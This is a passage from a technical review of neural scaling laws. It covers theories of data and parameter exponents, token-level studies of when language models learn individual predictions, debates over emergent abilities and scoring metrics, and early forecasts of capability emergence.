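Adjusting α lets the quantization model match any data exponent between 0 and 1. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the data exponent from two measurements, with no adjustable parameters.

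Their theory starts from how far back a model can use the text:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *t* between them, in proportion to *t*^(−*c*).
2. In a corpus of *D* tokens, random noise in such correlations is about 1/√*D*. A model can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than the noise, so the greatest usable distance grows as *D*^(1/(2*c*)).
3. The entropy of the next token falls toward its limit as *t*^(−*g*) when the context grows to *t* tokens.
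4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its usable distance, its reducible loss falls as *D*^(−*g*/(2*c*)).

| Corpus | Correlation exponent *c* | Entropy exponent *g* | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's stories written by GPT models) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 |

When Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of each corpus, the loss fell at about the predicted rates. Ten times as much data extends the usable distance by a factor of about 3.7 for the stories and 3.4 for Wikipedia. The curves for different context lengths also lined up on a single curve after rescaling by the two measured exponents, which is a stronger check than matching one slope.

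The prediction depends partly on language models, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the entropy exponent from the losses of trained models, though they found consistent values across several model designs. The tests covered only distances of a few tens of tokens, and the theory gives no exponent for the number of parameters.

If this theory is right, loss falls with more data because the model can use longer stretches of context, whereas in the quantization model it falls because the added data supplies enough examples of rarer skills. Both could happen at once, since following a longer argument may be a rare skill, but this theory predicts the curve without a list of skills.

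### Power laws without power-law data

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* challenges these theories more directly. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov removed the power law from the data. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, then generated sequences by stepping from point to point, with every neighbour equally likely to be chosen. No point was much more common than the rest. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next step.

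The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted better than exponential curves, with errors about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data. If the model had been learning equally common quanta that each needed the same number of parameters, its reducible loss would have fallen in a straight line as parameters increased and reached zero once it had room for every quantum.

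Power-law frequencies are therefore not necessary for a power law in loss, though they may still cause one in language. Predicting these walks requires learning a large table of probabilities, and a model can get each entry partly right, which violates the assumption that it has either learned a quantum or hasn't. Widening the spread of step probabilities also made the power laws cleaner.

In a second series of experiments, the three researchers kept the two-layer design and changed the text. The parameter exponent was 0.98 for sequences generated from the frequencies of word pairs, 0.55 for text written by a one-layer language model, and 0.50 for real web text. The structure of the text clearly affects how much a larger model helps. The data exponent changed much less, from 0.55 to 0.41.

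Yizhou Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes the exponents mainly to the design of the models. He is also among the researchers who proposed the Domino model, but here he argues against explaining scaling by the frequencies of skills. The account combines three sources of loss:

- **Width.** A model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so they overlap and interfere. The resulting loss is proportional to 1/width.
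- **Depth.** Many layers make similar small corrections, which average out one another's errors. This gives a loss proportional to 1/depth.
- **Training time.** The softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, needs very large differences between scores to make one token almost certain. The gradients shrink as the model gets closer, and the loss falls as time to the power −1/3.

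The number of parameters, *N*, is proportional to width² × depth. If width and depth grow together, *N* is proportional to width³, so a loss proportional to 1/width is proportional to *N*^(−1/3). In a single pass over the data, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, *D*, so the training-time term becomes *D*^(−1/3). Fitting the three terms to about 200 of DeepMind's runs gave exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data.

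Yizhou Liu compares the language model of older theories to a basket that holds a limited number of bricks, and an actual language model to a bottle that holds many gases under pressure. In Liu's account, every feature is present in the model from early on and gets clearer as the model grows. If so, skills would not have to wait for the model to have room for them, and new abilities would come from features becoming clear enough to use.

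The experiments with simplified text fit poorly with Yizhou Liu's theory, in which exponents hardly depend on the data. However, Liu assumes that only a few next tokens are likely, and word-pair sequences are much less predictable than real text, so the theory may not apply to them.

### Where the quanta account falls short

The fits to DeepMind's runs can be used to compare the theories. The quantization and Domino models predict the data exponent from the parameter exponent.

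| Theory or fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | 0.34 (chosen) | 0.25 |
| Domino model | 0.34 (chosen) | 0.34 |
| Yizhou Liu's three-part theory | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DeepMind's published fit | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The corrected data exponent is about five standard errors above the quantization model's prediction, which had looked close to the published fit. It is also higher than the parameter exponent, which is impossible under the model because the predicted data exponent, α/(α+1), is always less than the parameter exponent, α. This is evidence against the assumption that the time or data needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, but not against learning in order of frequency, since the Domino model keeps that order and its prediction is within about one standard error.

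Another piece of support has weakened for a similar reason. Michaud and colleagues sorted a language model's predictions into groups that seemed to need the same skill, and tentatively found that the group sizes matched the Pythia models' scaling exponent of 0.083. They had fitted that exponent without a floor on the loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refitted the same losses with a floor and got an exponent nearly twice as large, so the apparent match was with an exponent that was too low.

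The simplifying assumption that each token needs only one quantum also fails in real text. Michaud and colleagues found that loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes. The theory can accommodate this by letting several quanta help with one token, but it then becomes much harder to observe that each quantum is either learned or not.

The quanta theory has fared better in predicting that extra data should help a large model more than a small one that is already full, which follows if each quantum needs both room in the model and enough examples. DeepMind's formula adds separate penalties for parameters and data, so it predicts the same benefit for both models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, repeatedly on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. The larger models did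 benefit more from additional distinct text. A softened version of the quanta law, in which the limits on parameters and data blend into each other, gave the best fit. It fit both these runs and another team's better than the original quanta law and DeepMind's formula did. It may not fit better for models that see most of their text only once.

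## Experiments that follow single tokens and skills through training

A smooth loss curve could mean that a model learns skills one at a time or that it improves slightly at everything. To tell which is happening, researchers record the loss on individual predictions as a model trains, or across models of increasing size, and look for sudden drops that don't show up in the average.

### A toy task with 500 skills

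Michaud and colleagues first tested their quantization model on multitask sparse parity, an artificial task in which they knew every skill in advance. The input is a string of zeros and ones. The control bits at the start select one of 500 subtasks, and the 100 task bits that follow are random. For each subtask, the correct answer is 1 if the sum of three particular task bits is odd and 0 if it is even. The network has to learn which three bits matter.

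A smaller version of the task might have six task bits, 100110. If the control bits select a subtask that uses positions 1, 4 and 5, the sum is 3 and the answer is 1. If they select positions 3, 4 and 5, the sum is 2 and the answer is 0. Knowing only two of the three positions doesn't help, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and decides the answer. The task gives almost no partial credit, so it suits a theory of all-or-nothing skills.

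Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with a single hidden layer on 500 subtasks. The *k*-th subtask appeared with a frequency proportional to *k*^−1.4, so the hundredth appeared about 630 times less often than the first. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped sharply, at a different time for each one. The average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, close to a power law. Wider networks and networks trained on more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

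The measured exponents did not fully match the theory. For these frequencies, the theory predicts that loss falls with training steps at an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Part of the reason is that rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected. Learning time grew as a subtask's frequency to the power −0.81, where the theory assumes −1. Putting −0.81 into the theory's formula gives an exponent of about 0.35, which accounts for less than half of the gap. The data exponent was also higher than predicted when the frequencies fell off slowly. Michaud and colleagues suspect this happened because they stopped each run when the average test loss was lowest, before the network had learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they included subtasks learned after that point, the number learned grew with data about as predicted.

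### Single tokens in the Pythia models

Nobody can list the subtasks of real text, so Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on each of about 10 million tokens. Near-zero losses were by far the most common, and larger models had them on a larger share of tokens. Tokens with near-zero loss contributed little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had assigned a probability between about 1/32 and 1/1,000.

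Michaud and colleagues propose that loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes because each of these tokens depends on many quanta. They call such tokens "polygenic", a term borrowed from genetics. A token is "monogenic" if it depends on one quantum, so that its loss drops at a single model size. They acknowledge that loss would also improve gradually if there were no quanta. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, since the researchers had only one training run at each size.

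"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" groups predictions by the skill they need by comparing their gradients. If two predictions have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same internal mechanism for both. The paper takes 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted with confidence and sorts them into 400 groups by the similarity of their gradients. Many groups made sense. One held the next number in a numbered sequence, although the numbers differed. In a different model, trained on children's stories, one group held the commas that follow phrases of time such as "a few moments later".

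The method gives only rough estimates. On sparse parity, it estimated that group sizes fall off with an exponent of about −1.1, when the true exponent was −1.4. It also covered only easy predictions by a very small model, so it could not find the skills that models learn late.

### A learning time for every token

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, is the largest study of this kind. It followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics, books, papers and code.

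| What they varied | Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | 1.5 billion | 300 billion | One main run, with two more to compare tokens |
| Amount of data | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion | 50 |
| Model size | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion | 60 |

They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the loss of each held-out token:

$$\ell_i(a)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))\bigr],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

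Here *a* is the training step, the amount of data or the model size. The loss starts on a high plateau, drops by Δ, and settles on a lower plateau at ℓ^post. The learning time τ marks the middle of the drop, and λ sets how sudden it is. The loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in runs that started from different random parameters, which suggests that the timing depends more on the text than on chance.

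When they shifted every token's drop to a common centre, the drops had nearly the same average shape, whether the tokens came early or late. Across seven kinds of text, the typical size of a drop stayed within 5% of the overall median and its suddenness within 16%. The tokens differed mainly in when they dropped. Write *p*(τ) for the distribution of learning times and *g* for the average shape of the rate of descent. The speed at which the whole loss curve falls is then

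$$-\frac{dL}{da}\approx\int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

If the loss drops for twice as many tokens around step 10,000 as around step 50,000, the average loss falls about twice as fast around step 10,000. The measured learning times followed a long-tailed distribution, close to a power law, and the formula reproduced the fall in loss along all three axes. In smaller checks with different corpora and tokenizers, the formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in how fast the loss fell.

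Part of this agreement is automatic, because if a curve fits each token well, the average of the curves has to fit the average loss. It is more informative that the fit stays good when one shared shape replaces a million separate ones, because this means the learning times explain most of the average curve.

Wang and colleagues got more direct evidence from an experiment on artificial arithmetic, where they could set the difficulty of the data. They trained a small transformer on expressions with 1 to 10 operations and found that the shape of the loss curve followed the mix of difficulties in the data. When all ten lengths were equally common, the average loss fell in a nearly straight line, with no clear power law, even though the model still learned the short expressions first.

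### Disagreement about the shape of the curves

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* finds that the loss curves of individual tokens in OLMo-2 models are noisy and varied, with no obvious shared form, though a power law fits a substantial fraction of them well. Wang and colleagues reject the power-law description for their own tokens.

The difference between a sigmoid and a power law matters because a token whose loss follows a power law improves slowly, with no distinct moment when the model learns it. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect power laws, based on the same softmax effect that accounts for training time in Yizhou Liu's three-part theory. A noisy curve with one broad drop could fit either shape. A good sigmoid fit therefore shows that most of a token's improvement happens within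 a limited period, but not that the model either has a skill or lacks it.

### Reweighting the data

If learning times are real, developers should be able to use them to choose training data. Wang and colleagues estimated learning times for a billion tokens in a run of a 290-million-parameter model. They scored each training sample by the share of its tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they went back to step 2,000 and continued training with more high-scoring samples and fewer low-scoring ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture, and the speed-up was about 12% when they kept adjusting the mixture during training.

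The arithmetic task shows why this works. The most useful examples were those the model was about to learn. Examples far beyond its current ability were so useless that replacing the answers to 5% of the training examples, all from this group, with random wrong ones made almost no difference. Doing the same to examples the model had already learned made it forget them. Extra practice at the right moment made the drops happen earlier but did not make them larger.

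Wang and colleagues measured these gains as reductions in loss. A data mixture that lowers loss sooner may not teach the skills people want sooner, because it favours whatever the model can learn next.

### Which tokens come late

Gwern's thesis predicts that the last predictions to improve are those that need reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared the average learning times of different groups of tokens:

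| Property | Learned earlier | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Books, papers and general web pages | Explicit reasoning, questions and answers, and, last of all, code |
| How common the token is | Common | Rare |
| Context needed for 90% of the model's full predictive performance | Short | Long, with the latest tokens needing more than 256 tokens |

Mathematics and factual text fell in the middle. The first row looks like support for Gwern, and it is some of the best evidence so far that models learn reasoning-heavy text late. However, the three properties overlap. For example, the name of a variable defined 300 tokens earlier is rare, appears in code and needs a long context, so it has all three properties of a late token, but predicting it may take little more than remembering the name. These averages do not compare reasoning tokens with equally rare facts, so they cannot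 separate the effect of reasoning from that of rarity.

Late tokens are also only part of the text. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, counted how the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens changed while TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages:

| Loss during this training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout (already learned) | 51% |
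| Fell markedly (learned late) | 26% |
| High throughout (never learned) | 11% |
| Rose | 12% |

TinyLlama had already been through general pretraining, so the "already learned" category includes tokens it learned before this stage, and the shares would differ in a run from scratch. Still, the improvement came from only about a quarter of the tokens, and nearly half as many got worse. Lin and colleagues think the tokens whose loss stayed high are probably inherently unpredictable.

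Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, came to a similar view of the hardest tokens. They compared pairs of models that differed in initialization, the random values that parameters have before training starts. Smaller starting values gave a lower loss. To see where the gain fell, they sorted 4 billion held-out tokens into ten equal groups by difficulty, meaning the average loss of the two models. For each token they calculated

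$$\frac{2\,(p_{\text{small}}-p_{\text{standard}})}{p_{\text{small}}+p_{\text{standard}}}$$

where each *p* is the probability that one of the models gave to the correct token. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.67, close to the 0.69 nats by which the loss falls. Most tokens barely changed or got slightly worse, and a minority improved a lot.

The gain peaked on moderately to highly difficult tokens and was smaller on the hardest ones, which were mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. In a short derivation about a quadratic function, the gain appeared on the derivative, the slope and the location of the turning point, all of which follow from the preceding lines.

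This result counts against a literal reading of "the last bits are deepest", because much of a model's loss comes from tokens that no amount of reasoning would predict. It is more consistent with the claim that the *reducible* loss is mostly reasoning, since the tokens that improved often depended on context. But a token can depend on context without requiring reasoning, and Hang and colleagues sorted tokens by difficulty without labelling the ones that required reasoning. The better 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.9 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 4.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, which suggests a broad improvement. These gains came from a change of initialization, and a larger model might improve on different tokens.

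### Hidden steps within one prediction

A single token's loss curve can still hide sudden changes if predicting that token draws on several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these changes by splitting up the loss on each token. Their method, POLCA, picks a few dozen directions in the model's million-dimensional parameter space along which the loss surface curves sharply. It then estimates how much of each token's change in loss came from the parameters' movement in each direction during training. Tokens whose loss changes at the same time along the same direction probably depend on the same skill.

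One experiment applied POLCA to a small transformer that adds pairs of three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate the tokens that involved a carry, which made up only 51% of the best group. In the best POLCA group, they made up 97%. About a third of the POLCA groups also showed a sudden change after the ordinary loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

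In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups of tokens that share a grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The loss curve of a polygenic token may therefore be a sum of steps. The evidence is limited to very small models, and the skills found in English are elementary grammar. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the final labels partly by hand.

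### Components before composites

In the experiments so far, researchers started from tokens and inferred skills. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested skills directly, using 91 small tasks at about 20 points in each model's training. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

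Models from different families, trained on different data, reached 80% accuracy on the tasks in much the same order. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, with multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning near the end. The agreement dropped substantially when Liu, Sun and colleagues measured when each model reached a set fraction of its own best score on a task. They suggest that a weak model can reach that fraction without being good at the task.

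In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its components. Some of this pattern comes from arithmetic rather than from the model learning the parts first. If a model succeeds at each of two steps 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes both 72% of the time. Both components have then passed the 80% threshold for emergence and the composite has not, even if the model has no trouble combining them. This makes the exceptions more interesting. The composite came before one of its components in 19 cases and before both in three.

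Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. In their theory, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to κ/*p*, where *p* is how often the data require the skill and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the model has already learned. Learning a component skill lowers κ for the composite, but the composite can still be learned first if the data require it often enough. They built a version of sparse parity in which some subtasks were components of others. When the composites were only slightly more common than the components, networks learned the components first. When the composites were five times as common, networks learned most of them first, apparently by a direct route. They have not tested the theory on large language models.

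This qualifies the idea that models must learn easy skills before hard ones. The order depends on the data as well as on the skills, so if a developer adds many worked examples of a complex task, the model might learn it before some of its supposed prerequisites.

### From late tokens to useful skills

A learning time shows when a model learned to predict a token, but linking that prediction to something a user would want takes further evidence. Lin and colleagues provide some by training a reference model on high-quality mathematical text, then continuing to train TinyLlama while counting only the 60% of tokens on which its loss most exceeded the reference model's. Average accuracy on nine mathematics tests reached 38.1%, compared with 21.6% when every token counted. Skill clearly depends on which tokens a model improves on. However, the reference model had been trained on carefully chosen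 mathematics, and the tokens it helped select partly reflected that choice. Without such data, the gain was at most 3.3 points.

A token's loss also reflects only part of its role in training. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points out that a model learns both to predict each token and to use it as context for later ones, and that the same token can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. For example, a surprising experimental result in a scientific paper may never become predictable but still teach the model a great deal about predicting the discussion that follows.

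These experiments are also limited in scale. Wang and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with about 1/200 of Chinchilla's compute. Liu, Sun and colleagues followed a 13-billion-parameter model for up to a trillion tokens, about an eighth of Chinchilla's compute, but they chose tasks easy enough for a 1-billion-parameter model. The tokens that require a frontier model's distinctive skills would mostly be ones that these smaller models never learned, and among those the method cannot distinguish a step in a difficult proof from a typing error.

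## Sudden abilities, loss thresholds and the choice of metric

Scores on whole tasks can also jump suddenly, and researchers disagree about whether the jumps come from the models or from the scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it.

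| Task | Model family | Size at which the ability appeared | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (all or some subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
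| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3's developers had suggested that the last task might need a different kind of model. PaLM later performed the task with much the same design and more compute. Small models' scores had shown no sign of this improvement.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the correct answers fell while the scores stayed near chance. But they thought this was only part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks.

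### Exact match and partial credit

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. If a model adds 4,821 and 7,356 and writes 12,187 instead of 12,177, exact-match scoring gives it zero, the same score as 99,999 would get. A metric that counts wrong digits scores 12,187 as the better answer.

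By the *p^k* formula, a model that gets each digit right with probability *p* gets all five right with probability *p*⁵, and it makes 5(1 − *p*) mistakes on average. In this invented series of models, the loss per digit halves from each row to the next:

| Loss per digit (nats) | Probability of the right digit | Whole answer right | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
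| 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 78% | 0.2 |

The first two models look equally incapable by exact match, although the second makes far fewer mistakes. A small test makes this worse, because the first model would probably score exactly zero on 100 questions. It would take thousands of questions to show that its accuracy is above zero.

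Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn an output into the right answer), performance improved smoothly. With a larger test set, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

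They also looked at published BIG-Bench results. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench emergent abilities on one of Wei's lists appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics. In another experiment, they made smooth improvement in image classifiers look sudden by giving credit only when a network labelled several images in a row correctly.

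This shows that a metric can create a jump, but it doesn't show that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that language models might still have emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The formula divides the range of scores by the typical step between one model and the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10, or 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

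### Scores plotted against loss

Chinchilla passed the MMLU threshold with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so model size alone cannot determine when the ability appears. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss rather than model size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, using the same data mixture and tokenizer. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens.

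On each benchmark, the scores of all three models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger one that reached the same loss sooner. When the researchers plotted scores against compute, the curves separated on most tasks. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and between 33 and 500 billion training tokens, mostly followed the shared curves too.

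The benchmarks fell into two groups:

| Behaviour as loss fell | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scores improved from the start | Eight tests of factual recall, common sense, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to |
| Scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then rose | MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K |

Du and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to difficulty. One of the reading tests in the first group used the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, with worked examples in the prompt, so the format alone does not explain why MMLU scores stayed flat. The common threshold is less surprising given that the second group contains two similar exams and two versions of one mathematics test.

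To test whether the metric caused the threshold, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first was the probability the model gave the correct option, which also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2. The second was the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

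The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but the models were not getting better at answering the questions. A model that always gives each of four options a probability of 1/4 has a Brier score of (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75. One that is always certain of option A scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident. Du and colleagues' models did not beat 0.75 until their loss fell below about 2.2.

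This is good evidence of a real threshold on the two exams. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, because the researchers scored only whether the final answer was right, and all-or-nothing scoring could produce much of the flat stretch.

### From a loss threshold to a jump in size

Du and colleagues redefined an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. For a fixed amount of training data, they wrote the loss of a model with *N* parameters as

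$$L(N)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *L*∞ is the loss that an unlimited number of parameters would reach on that data. If the ability appears when the loss falls below η, the model needs at least this many parameters:

$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Below that size the score stays at chance, and above it the score rises as the loss falls. More data lowers *L*∞, so the ability appears in a smaller model. Suppose an ability requires a loss of 2.05 nats on DeepMind's corpus. By the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model would need about 38 billion parameters if it trained on 300 billion tokens, as Gopher did, but only about 10.5 billion if it trained on 1.4 trillion, as Chinchilla did.

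The threshold of 2.05 is invented, since Du and colleagues' figure of 2.2 applies only to their own corpus and tokenizer. Their definition does not explain why an ability appears at one loss rather than another. They also warn that further thresholds may not exist at larger scales.

### How a multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options

Even without a threshold, accuracy on a multiple-choice test is harder to predict than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation from one to the other:

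1. The model gives the correct option a log-probability, out of everything it could write next.
2. Taking the exponential turns this into a probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the available options gives the correct option's share.
4. The answer counts as right if the correct option has the largest share.

The first two steps involve only the correct option, while the last two also depend on the wrong ones. Here are three invented models answering the same question with four options:

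| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Loss on the correct option (nats) | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Probability of the most likely wrong option | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 50% | 40% | 43% |
| Answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

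Models A and B have the same loss on the correct option, but only A answers correctly. Model C has a lower loss than either and still gets the question wrong, because it gives a plausible wrong option even more probability than the correct one.

To measure how much this matters, the researchers scored five families of models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute within each family. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. Only about 40% of questions reached that level when the score was the correct option's share of the probability across all the options, and the correlation was even weaker for accuracy. Using the Brier score did not restore the strong correlation, because that score also depends on the probabilities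 of the wrong options.

The probabilities of right and wrong options often rose together as compute increased. A model may learn that the answer to a chemistry question should be the name of an element, which makes all four elements on the list more likely. Lower loss on the correct answer is therefore weak evidence of hidden progress on a multiple-choice task. The same objection applies to some early evidence against emergence. Du and colleagues point to a study of BIG-Bench in which right and wrong answers both became steadily easier to predict during training, and their probabilities diverged only near the end.

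### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Most scaling charts show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not.

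As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see either a sudden leap or a smooth rise, depending on luck. Successful and failed runs still formed separate clusters when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any digit of the answer. Models with too few layers never succeeded, so there was also a minimum size.

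Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU. They reset the last layers of the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and retrained it on news text mixed with 10% MMLU examples. Some runs scored almost nothing because they had not relearned how to give a valid answer, while others scored at or above chance. The split also appeared in the runs' loss on MMLU, but not in their loss on the training text. This experiment is mostly about learning the answer format, which is simpler than learning the knowledge that MMLU tests.

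Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, compared several abilities using one continuous measure, squared error. Their small transformer read sequences of points, each generated by repeatedly applying its own hidden rotation. The input switched between sequences, with a label showing which one was starting or resuming. To predict the first point after a switch back to an earlier sequence, the model had to use the label to recall the right one. For later points, it could work out the sequence from the points themselves.

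The model got gradually better at continuing the first sequence it saw. After a switch back, it learned to predict the later points long before the first one. Its error on that first point stayed high for more than 10 million training examples and then fell sharply. When the researchers swapped the labels, the trained model got the first point wrong but predicted the later ones as well as before. It had evidently learned two separate methods at different times. The researchers used the same measure throughout, so the choice of measure can't explain why one ability appeared suddenly and another did not. Daniels and colleagues saw a similar gap in OLMo checkpoints between the first and second words of answers on a translation task.

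Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of such jumps. They studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved checkpoints. The timing varied with the seed, though the jump usually came earlier in larger models.

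The jumps coincided with changes in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. The researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already do much of the task but was not attending to the right tokens. These are simple tasks in small models, and it is unknown whether a jump in mathematical skill has a similar cause.

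### Warnings before an ability appears

If an ability depends on a known internal mechanism, researchers may be able to predict it before it appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Induction needs an attention head that looks at the previous token, so Howe used the formation of that head as an early sign of induction.

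In 30 small transformers trained on an artificial language, induction appeared a median of 975 steps after the warning, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss was just as accurate at ranking the runs by when induction would appear, but it gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new runs without changing it. It predicted when induction would appear to within 150 steps in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a new language.

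In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the warning gave a false alarm in all ten runs that Howe had set up so that induction could not develop. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed these false alarms. The 975-step gap more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, though the warning still tended to come about 84% of the way to emergence.

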